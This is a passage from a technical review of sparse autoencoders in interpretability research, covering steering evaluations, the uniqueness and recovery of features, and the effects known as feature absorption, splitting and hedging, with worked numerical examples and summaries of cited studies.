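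This test combines recall and precision, but the result depends on what is in the held-out set. A judge who applied the description "dogs" to the 1,000 photographs would misjudge 20 photographs of leashes and score 98%. If the set had no leashes, the judge would score 100%. A judge who predicted that the latent never fires would still be right 88% of the time, so the score means little unless the set includes enough activating examples and enough near misses. A low score could mean either that the latent is incoherent or that the description is bad.

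### Steering

The tests so far concern when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. Steering adds the latent's direction to the activation, and that direction comes from the decoder. Most SAEs learn separate weights for the encoder and decoder, so a latent could fire on exactly the right inputs and still have an unexpected effect when used for steering.

Steering worked in an experiment by Pach and colleagues, who attached an SAE to the image-processing part of LLaVA, a language model that also accepts pictures. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a love poem and raised a latent whose top images showed pencils. As they raised it, the poem turned from love to pencils. They also raised 1,000 latents one at a time and asked for a one-word description of the white image. The similarity between the word and the latent's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random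 pairs of words and images average 0.185 and correct pairs average 0.283.

A good result for the dog latent would be LLaVA reporting a dog. If LLaVA instead described someone going for a walk, the latent would still have a clear effect, but "dog" would be the wrong label. A test that measures only how much the output changes would miss the error.

In an ICLR 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better explanation scores are also better for steering, which would let researchers choose SAEs by those scores. They compared 90 SAEs, covering five types at six levels of sparsity for each of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents with descriptions and used them to steer the model's answers to ten instructions. They used half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it. A language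 model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a latent that makes the model mention dogs in every answer can still score zero if the answers are ungrammatical.

They measured the relation between interpretability and steering with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the SAEs in pairs. It is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no tendency. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs. The relation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token, and was not statistically significant at any other sparsity level.

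Many latents barely affected the output, so Wang and colleagues also selected the ones that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 out of 2. The correlation between these scores and interpretability then fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero.

They conclude that the gap between interpretability and steering widens among the most useful latents. However, the interpretability score was still the average for the SAE, while the steering score now came from a selected few of its latents. They also tried several selections for each SAE and kept the best, which may have added noise. The result shows that an SAE's average interpretability score is a poor guide to how well its best latents steer, but it doesn't show whether a latent with a good label steers better than one with a bad label.

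### Whether the network uses the latent

Even successful steering doesn't show that the network normally uses the latent. Researchers often push a latent far beyond its usual range, and the network may then respond in ways it never does to ordinary inputs. Claiming that the network uses the latent means claiming that the latent matches a true feature, and this is the hardest of the five claims to test.

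A more direct test would remove the latent's contribution on ordinary photographs of dogs and check whether the network becomes worse at recognising them. Repeating the test on the leash photographs would help show whether "dog" is the right label. If the network also became worse at recognising leashes, it would probably be using the latent for something broader than dogs. If nothing changed in either case, the network might be ignoring the latent, or the same information might be available in other latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

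Fereidouni and colleagues come closest to this kind of test. They suppressed latents associated with one concept, such as a news topic, and measured how much accuracy the language model lost on that concept compared with others. One of their methods reduces each activation value according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept. With this method, intervening on SAE latents was more selective than intervening on the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the whole latent to zero instead, SAE interventions were more selective in only 19 of 40, about what one would expect by chance.

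The network's answers evidently depend on information in those latents. But the interventions changed many latents at once, so they can't show that any single latent is a unit the network uses. The difference between the two methods also suggests that many of the latents carried information about other concepts, and that removing the latents completely destroyed this information.

### Concept cones

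A concept may have no latent of its own and still be available as a combination of several latents. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, test for this by comparing SAEs with concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which learn a direction for each concept from human labels. Both methods use nonnegative codes, so an SAE can add its directions in any amounts but cannot subtract them. The vectors it can build this way form a cone.

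The SAE in the earlier worked example had the directions d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), d₂ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0, −1). A CBM concept with the direction (0.8, 0.6) lies inside the cone because it equals 0.75 d₁ + 0.35 d₂. The direction (0, 1) lies outside the cone, and its closest approximation is 0.8 d₁, which has a squared length of 0.64 instead of 1. Rocchi and colleagues define coverage as the total squared length of the reconstructed concept directions divided by that of the originals. For these two concepts it would be 1.64/2, or 0.82. Their calculation also includes a sparsity penalty, which favours combinations of a few latents.

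Coverage alone is misleading, since directions that point everywhere can build almost anything, and SAEs with random weights had higher coverage than trained ones. Rocchi and colleagues therefore add three measures. R² is the share of variance in the CBM's concept values that a linear map can predict from the SAE's code. F1 compares the 20 most active concepts on each image according to the two methods. Alignment is the average correlation between latents and their closest CBM concepts, in both direction and activity. These are the results for bird images with DINOv2:

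| SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.750 | 0.943 | 0.107 | 0.140 |
| JumpReLU | 0.752 | 0.941 | 0.108 | 0.139 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.631 | 0.832 | 0.121 | 0.084 |
| BatchTopK | 0.377 | 0.873 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| Archetypal | 0.369 | 0.874 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| TopK | 0.141 | 0.859 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| TopK, untrained | 0.737 | 0.771 | 0.090 | 0.102 |

(A matching pursuit SAE picks its latents one after another, each to explain what the previous ones left over. An archetypal SAE builds its directions out of real activations.)

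ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs came closest to the CBM on every measure except F1. They may have had an advantage, because Rocchi and colleagues matched sparsity only where they could, and in their TopK experiments allowing more active latents raised coverage, R² and F1. Allowing more active latents also made the directions of individual latents less similar to those of individual concepts. Moderate sparsity and a dictionary about twice as wide as the activation gave the best compromise. In the ResNet-50 image model, the last of four stages gave the best match overall.

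The high R² is consistent with the low F1 and alignment because nearly all the information in the CBM's concepts is present in the SAE's code, but it is spread over many latents, few of which correspond to one concept. A classifier could therefore detect dogs accurately from the SAE's code even if the SAE had no dog latent. The CBM is also an imperfect standard, because its "dog" direction might also encode leashes if most of the labelled dogs wore them.

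## Why accurate sparse reconstruction was expected to yield concepts

Researchers had a reason to expect that an SAE would find concepts without any labels. The argument has four premises:

1. Activations are sparse sums of true features.
2. Only one decomposition is both accurate and as sparse as possible.
3. Training an SAE finds that decomposition.
4. The true features match human concepts.

If all four are true, low reconstruction error with few active latents is good evidence that the latents stand for concepts. But an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning concepts if any of the four is false.

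### Are activations sparse sums of features?

In symbols, the claim is x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M. Each a is the direction of a true feature, each z is that feature's strength, and most of the strengths are zero on any one input. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition occurs when the number of features, M, exceeds the number of dimensions. The main argument for superposition is that a language model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. Superposition would also explain why individual neurons looked so hard to interpret.

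Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, disputes this explanation. Its working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable as they are. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing comes from neurons growing offshoots during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

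Cammarata also retrained Inception v1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. The new version had a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, and Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict. The 90% figure for Qwen is much less certain because, as Cammarata acknowledges, it depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored and on what counts as one thing.

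A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements, though from only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But this was an easy test, because the comparison passages were random text, which contains few near misses. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

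In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, so it looks like a mixture only if one ignores its output. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a model's MLP layers are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model computes something.

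*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026), pushes back by extending the test of switching off weak neurons to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. These counts would make a full explanation of one prediction very long, but they don't show that individual neurons are mixed.

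If the Goodfire and Anthropic results hold up, they weaken the case for needing SAEs more than they weaken the premise. An MLP layer whose neurons each represented one feature would still produce sparse sums of features, but the features would be the neurons themselves, so finding them wouldn't require an SAE. But much SAE work is done on the residual stream, whose entries are not neurons in this sense because no layer applies a non-linear function to them one by one. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

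Another problem is that some features may not be single directions. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with several latents, each for one arc, but no single latent will then represent the day of the week.

### Is the decomposition unique?

Suppose an image model has two true features, "dog" along (1, 0) and "leash" along (0, 1), each with a strength of 0.7 when present. Dictionary A contains these two directions. Dictionary B contains (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), neither of which matches a true feature.

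| Photograph | Activation | Code with A | Code with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | (0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0) | (2, 1.5) |
| Leash only | (0, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) | (1.5, 2) |
| Dog and leash | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | (3.5, 3.5) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three activations exactly, as would infinitely many others, so we can identify the right one by its sparsity but not by its reconstruction error. A is sparser because it needs four active latents across the three photographs, while B needs six.

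If every dog is on a leash and every leash has a dog, only the last row remains, and A and B both need two active latents. A single latent pointing along the diagonal would do better than either because it reconstructs the photograph on its own. If the two strengths varied a little between photographs, one latent would no longer be enough, but the usual sparsity penalty would still be lower for the wrong pair of directions. Tilting the two directions towards each other, to about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), reduces the sum of the code by about a quarter, as long as neither strength is more than twice the other. Such data contain no evidence that dogs and leashes are separate things, so no method can separate them without outside information.

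Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. If the person had a very limited vocabulary, the single word "sidewalktree" would be efficient. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would then have as many words as someone with "tree" and "sidewalk". Inputs that contain one feature without the other create the pressure to separate the two.

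Often the dependence runs only one way. Every poodle is a dog, but not every dog is a poodle. Peng and colleagues show that in this case the data can settle when each latent fires without settling its direction. Suppose that a photograph of a poodle contains both the dog direction and the poodle direction at strength 1. Then

dog + poodle = 1.5 × dog + (poodle − 0.5 × dog)

Both versions use two latents, and the poodle latent fires on exactly the same photographs in each. But steering with the two poodle latents would have different effects, because one of them also subtracts some of "dog".

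In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) derive a classic condition under which a sparse decomposition is provably unique. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most s feature directions, and every set of 2s directions must be linearly independent. If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s directions that added up to zero, which linear independence rules out. Each activation therefore has only one code. If the data also cover the whole range of sparse codes, the directions themselves are unique, up to order and scale, among dictionaries of the same size that meet the same condition.

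Ordinary SAE training does not enforce that independence, so SAEs lack this guarantee, although Squires and Ravikumar note that one can run checks after training. They also describe a case where the constraints are too weak. If one assumes only that the features are statistically independent and that their strengths follow normal distributions with equal variance, any rotation of the features fits the data equally well.

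Peng and colleagues extend uniqueness to dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that there are M true features, that at most K are active on any input, and that the inputs include every combination of K features at varied strengths. They also assume that small groups of directions are well separated. They prove that any other dictionary meeting this separation condition needs at least K active latents on some inputs to reconstruct every activation exactly, and at least 2K on some inputs if it has fewer than M latents in total.

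This is a strong result, but real activations come from text that doesn't contain every combination of features. Both theorems also assume exact reconstruction, whereas actual SAEs often leave 10% or more of the variance unexplained. Many different dictionaries could fit the variance that is explained about equally well.

### Does training find it?

Training could fail by getting stuck before it reaches the lowest possible reconstruction error. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that an SAE can also fail at the lowest possible error, because the true feature directions minimise the error but can still give the wrong code. Their proof covers a simple SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They assume that features sharing dimensions point in opposite directions or form polygons, as in the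 toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

In one of their examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself. The other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension and mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation exactly, even though the strongest feature has shrunk to a fifth of its true value, the next strongest has vanished, and the weakest now looks strongest. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the activation would be identical if the second feature had a strength of 0.2 and the third were absent, and that explanation is sparser than the true one.

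These errors do not occur when only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that as the probability of each feature being absent approaches 1, the SAE's best solution recovers the true features, and that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as features. They conclude that full recovery generally fails when features are less sparse. They also call full recovery mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity, but the proof does not support a claim that strong, because most SAEs have biases and many have encoder weights separate from the decoder's. A large model might also represent features that often occur together in nearly perpendicular directions, which would cause much less cancellation than opposed directions do.

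An ordinary SAE minimises error in the activation, where features are mixed, because the true features are unknown. Cui and colleagues change the loss to give more weight to errors in dimensions that seem to carry one feature than in those that seem to carry several. They judge whether a dimension carries one feature or several from its variance, on the theory that a dimension with one feature fires rarely but strongly. On synthetic data with many features active at once, the reweighted SAE recovered the true features more accurately than an ordinary one, although the two reconstructed activations about equally well. In Pythia-160M, reweighting raised automated explanation scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers, with gains from 0.8 to 6.9 points. This is a useful improvement, but the method needs some dimensions to mix fewer features than others.

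#### What the encoder assumes

The type of encoder also limits what training can find. ReLU and JumpReLU latents suit only concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. Hindupur and colleagues show that each latent in a TopK SAE fires in a wedge-shaped region, which suits concepts at different angles from the origin but not two concepts in the same direction at different distances. Using the same k for every input is a further assumption, since some concepts may need one dimension and others many.

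Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 scores for clusters that no flat boundary could isolate, and TopK SAEs had large errors on clusters with more dimensions than k. Their own design, SpaDE, measures the distance from the activation to each latent's learned prototype, then turns the distances into sparse weights that add up to 1. It handled both kinds of cluster better, and its latents were more specific to one class in a small language model trained on formal languages and in the image model DINOv2. But SpaDE has assumptions too, and Hindupur and colleagues doubt that any one architecture is best for all data.

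Most encoders also choose the whole code in one step, which can cause false positives. In the worked example at the start, latent 2 fired only because its direction overlapped with d₁. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that one-step recovery is guaranteed only when all the directions are nearly perpendicular. The directions for related things, such as dogs and wolves, may well overlap more than that.

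Their alternative is matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. In the worked example, it would choose d₁ at strength 2, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so latent 2 would stay off. On images of handwritten digits, the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed better than four one-step SAEs at every sparsity level tested. It tended to choose latents resembling whole digits first and pen strokes later. But in Rocchi and colleagues' comparison on bird images, it had the lowest alignment with labelled concepts, below even an untrained TopK SAE.

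#### Different seeds, different latents

If a unique decomposition exists and training finds it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree, but they often don't. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that changing only the random seed for an SAE's starting weights can lead to a substantially different dictionary. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2 also disagreed about most of their influential latents, but an added penalty nearly eliminated the disagreement, so most of it came from the training method rather than from a lack of shared structure in the model.

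Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that one-step encoders were partly responsible, because errors in the code affect every update to the dictionary. They first tested the encoder separately, on synthetic data. For one SAE with nearly correct directions, keeping the directions fixed and solving for the best code for each input raised the correlation with the true code from 0.833 to 0.975. The same procedure made little difference when the directions were badly wrong.

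Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, searches step by step for a sparse code that fits each input under the current dictionary, instead of using a learned encoder. It then recalculates the active values without the sparsity penalty, which makes them too small, and updates the dictionary with an extra penalty when latents that are active together point in similar directions. Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two image models and two small language models. To measure agreement between seeds, they paired the latents from two runs and averaged the similarity of their directions. ConSDL scored 0.84, which was 17.6% above the average of the other methods but only 1.9% above the best of them. It also scored 0.78 on how closely latents matched in which inputs they fired on and how strongly, 13.3% above the best alternative.

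Agreement between seeds is necessary for the argument but not sufficient, because a method can make the same mistake every time. A high agreement score can also be misleading. In one test on the image model CLIP, removing the penalty on similar latents raised agreement between directions from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were then duplicates. More consistent latents were also no better at detecting concepts. On 113 text classification tasks in Pythia-160M, using the single best latent for each task, ConSDL and the best ordinary SAEs both scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

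### Do true features match human concepts?

Even an SAE that recovered every true feature might not give us concepts. A language model learns whatever helps it predict text, and its training objective has no term that rewards using human categories. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a model may solve a task with shortcuts, or with internal variables that only partly match the labels people give them.

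The "John" neuron, for example, has a simple effect, but it doesn't stand for a topic that a reader would find in both passages, since password crackers and Gospel authors share only the name. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John". A person who knows what the neuron adds can still describe it in a few words, but other features might need a paragraph or depend on statistical patterns that nobody has noticed. A feature could also be very close to a familiar concept but have a different boundary, like the latent in Zhang and colleagues' study that seemed to mean "b near the start" instead of "starts with b". Someone who gives such a feature the familiar name will be wrong in the cases where the two differ.

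Peng and colleagues, however, point out that some concepts, including "five", "river", "red" and "to drink", have a word in essentially every language. They suggest that efficient sparse descriptions of the world tend towards the same concepts, which would lead networks and people to similar concepts. The comparison is suggestive, but people also share bodies and needs, which probably explains why every language has words for "knee" and "to drink". Language models don't have bodies. They do learn from text written by people, so their features should overlap a good deal with common human concepts, but each feature still needs to be tested against its label.

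### The atomic-features reply

Some researchers doubt that SAEs find anything fixed, because the features they learn vary with the seed and dictionary size. Peng and colleagues reply that this variation is compatible with a fixed set of true features, which they call atoms. They argue that an SAE has room for only some of the atoms and recovers those most common in its training data.

They call this the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the total of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. An SAE with m latents is guaranteed to recover atom i if

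pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The SAE must be close to the lowest possible error and allow the right number of active latents. It also needs data in which, for any two atoms, each sometimes appears without the other. A version for hierarchies, such as dogs and poodles, guarantees recovery of when each atom fires but not of its exact direction.

The proof first shows that if an SAE accurately reconstructs inputs made from a given set of atoms, some group of its latents must span nearly the same space as those atoms. The overlaps between the spaces for different sets then isolate individual atoms. For example, if one group of latents spans "dog" and "leash" and another spans "dog" and "ball", the only direction they share is "dog".

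The guarantee is weak in practice. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of m. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, that is about 360 atoms times an unknown constant. SAEs recovered many more atoms than this in simulations, so the bound is probably far from the best possible.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

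The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE will have a match in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues compared latents by when they fired instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist in the larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

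SAEs trained on different datasets should also share the features that are common in both datasets. Between pairs of training sets, including one that compared Wikipedia-based datasets with others, 26–59% of directions matched. When Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, as a baseline, most pairs had almost no matches and none had more than 15%. The overlap between SAEs therefore isn't just a result of the datasets having similar overall variance.

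The third prediction is that a sufficiently large SAE will contain both broad and narrow features. Researchers had often seen a broad latent in a small SAE split into narrower ones in a larger SAE, which suggested that the broad feature was never a stable unit. On labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, average F1 was highest at every level for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAEs grew and then recovered at the largest sizes, though this dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest. The largest Gemini SAE also contained latents for "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns or rösti", each narrower than the last.

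Peng and colleagues suggest that many confusing latents are "molecules", or combinations of several atoms. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers franchise. The largest SAE had separate latents for these. This account is more tentative, because Peng and colleagues used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, and some of those may be molecules too.

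These results are good evidence against the view that SAE latents are mostly accidents of dictionary size or training data. However, a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. That is far closer than random directions would be in a space of thousands of dimensions, but one latent could still include something that the other lacks. Embedding models also produce one vector for a whole text and are trained to place related texts close together, so their features may be easier to recover than those in the middle layers of a model that generates text.

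The theory also gives the least assurance about rare features. An SAE with m latents has a guarantee only for atoms that are common compared with everything it leaves out, and making it larger extends the guarantee to progressively rarer atoms. An atom for a rare but dangerous behaviour would be among the last covered, however important it was.

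## When a lower training loss means worse features

If several dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the training loss neither favours nor penalises the meaningful one. It is worse if a dictionary of wrong latents has the lower loss, because longer training, more data and a better optimiser then all lead away from the true features. Both terms of the SAE loss can cause this. The sparsity penalty can favour merging features that occur together, and the reconstruction error can favour blending a feature that has no latent of its own into the latents for other features.

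### Feature absorption

Suppose an image model represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions of length one. A photograph of a dog contains both at strength 1, and a photograph of any other animal contains only "animal". An SAE with one latent per direction reconstructs the dog photograph exactly, with two active latents and a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 before multiplying by λ.

The loss is lower if the dog latent points halfway between the animal and dog directions. The activation for a dog has length √2, so this latent alone can reconstruct it perfectly with a value of about 1.41, which reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.41. The animal latent can no longer fire on dogs, which only requires an encoder that subtracts the dog direction from the animal direction. It still fires on every other animal, so someone who looks at its strongest activations will see only animals. Its precision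 is perfect, but if dogs make up 30% of the animals in the data, its recall is only 70%.

Partial merging lowers the loss too. Suppose that the dog latent points along dog + δ × animal, rescaled to length one:

| δ | Animal latent on a dog | Dog latent on a dog | Sparsity penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

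Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They prove that the penalty falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. (Their proof lets the decoder columns vary in length, so the penalty falls to 1 instead of 1.41.) They also trained SAEs with four latents on synthetic activations made from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature appeared only with a general one, the general feature's latent did not fire whenever the specific feature was present, as in the dog example.

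Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a token as the test concept. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on the token "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction. Deleting the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than deleting any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from it, deleting it no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been relying on the "S" information in that latent.

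They then measured how often absorption happens. For each letter, they found the latent or latents that best predicted it, and collected the tokens on which all of these were inactive but the probe correctly detected the letter. They counted a token as absorbed if another latent's direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's and that latent affected the model's answer much more than any other did. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

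Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and SAEs trained for the study on two other small models. It occurred even in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty but limit how many latents can be active, so merging features frees a slot for another latent. Absorption rates were higher in SAEs with fewer active latents and in wider SAEs, which have more latents for specific features that a general feature can merge into.

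These rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since a wide SAE has latents for many individual words and each word has a fixed first letter. It is less certain how much absorption affects a concept like deception, where a latent's failure to fire would matter more. In SAEs for image models, Grandien and colleagues found that absorption systematically damaged concept hierarchies. They saw both complete absorption and a "soft" form, in which the general latent weakens as the specific one strengthens, as in the middle row of the table.

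Absorption loses no information, because an animal is present whenever either latent fires. But a user would have to know which latents to combine, and "starts with S" could be spread over the latents for many separate words.

### Feature splitting

A larger SAE often has several specific latents where a small SAE has one general latent. This is called feature splitting, and it can happen because merged latents represent the same input with fewer active latents. If every animal in the data were a dog or a cat, latents for "animal and dog" and "animal and cat" would represent each animal photograph with one active latent, making a separate "animal" latent unnecessary.

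In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". To count such splits, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They recorded a split whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

A clean split does little harm, because the new latents have obvious labels and together cover the original concept. Absorption is worse, because it leaves the general latent with a label that is wrong for some inputs, and those exceptions are hard to guess. Larger dictionaries don't necessarily lose their general latents. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, the latent for words beginning with "a" recovered at the largest sizes, and its earlier dip seems to have come more from sparsity than from width.

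The same reduction in the sparsity penalty can produce latents for mere combinations of concepts. A red triangle adds 2 to the penalty with separate latents for "red" and "triangle", but 1.41 with one latent for both together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, cite earlier work on SAEs that learn a "red triangle" feature for this reason.

### Feature hedging

Wider SAEs have more absorption, but an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features has a different problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error.

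Suppose that the SAE has only one latent for "animal" and "dog". 30% of activations contain "animal" alone, 10% contain both features, and the rest contain neither. A latent that points along "animal" misses the "dog" component in 10% of activations, so its average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards "dog" makes the reconstruction of other animals slightly worse but recovers part of the "dog" component, which reduces the average error to 0.07. The best single latent is therefore about 0.96 × animal + 0.29 × dog, which is not the direction of either feature.

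Chanin and colleagues calculated loss curves for the same proportions and found that the minimum lay between the two features, with or without a sparsity penalty. They also trained one-latent SAEs on pairs of synthetic features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one cleanly, although the decoder's constant term picked up some of the other. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the latent included some of the second, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not help because the mixed latent fired no more often than a clean one. When the second feature was less likely to appear with the first than without it, the latent *subtracted* some of the second, and a stronger penalty did not help there either. A strong enough penalty prevented mixing when the two were positively correlated but could each appear alone. With two latents, the SAE learned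 both kinds of correlated pair correctly.

In a language model, the test has to be indirect. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, made a version with 64 extra latents, and trained both on another 250 million tokens. If the old latents contained pieces of features that now had latents of their own, they should lose those pieces. The researchers measured how far the old latents had shifted along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the shift along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for bigger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

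In one case, a single added latent came to fire on references to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. This fits the theory well. The general measure is less conclusive, because it assumes that the new latents are closer to true features than the old mixtures were.

No choice of SAE width avoids both feature hedging and feature absorption. Hedging increases as an SAE gets narrower, and absorption increases as it gets wider. The same SAE can do both, since even very wide SAEs seem to miss features.

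### The wrong number of active latents

Mixing can also occur when the dictionary has room for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. A TopK SAE with two latents and k = 1 is enough to see why. Let "dog" and "leash" be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose that 40% of photographs contain only a dog, 40% only a leash and 20% both. The average photograph contains 1.2 features, so k = 1 is too low. This table compares the true dictionary with one whose dog latent tilts towards "leash", to about (0.92, 0.38):

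| Photographs | Share | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, tilted dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 40% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Leash only | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and leash | 20% | 1 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The wrong dictionary has about 40% less error at the same sparsity, so anyone comparing the two on a sparsity-fidelity plot at this L0 would choose it. If both latents could fire on the last group, the true dictionary would have no error and tilting would gain nothing. But setting k = 2 for every photograph would not single out the true dictionary, because many wrong pairs of directions can also reconstruct everything exactly when both latents are always available.

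In the first-letter experiments on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with a low L0 tended to learn letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to learn latents with low precision and high recall. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against calling these values optimal, because the results also varied by letter. In the hedging experiments, a very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a narrow dictionary did.

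### Why token-level training favours wording

Most SAEs for language models encode one token at a time, and the loss weights the error at every token equally. An activation contains information about both the token itself and the passage around it. *Tokenized SAEs*, an early study, compared activations in full passages with those the model produced when given only the last token. The two were consistently similar, even in later layers.

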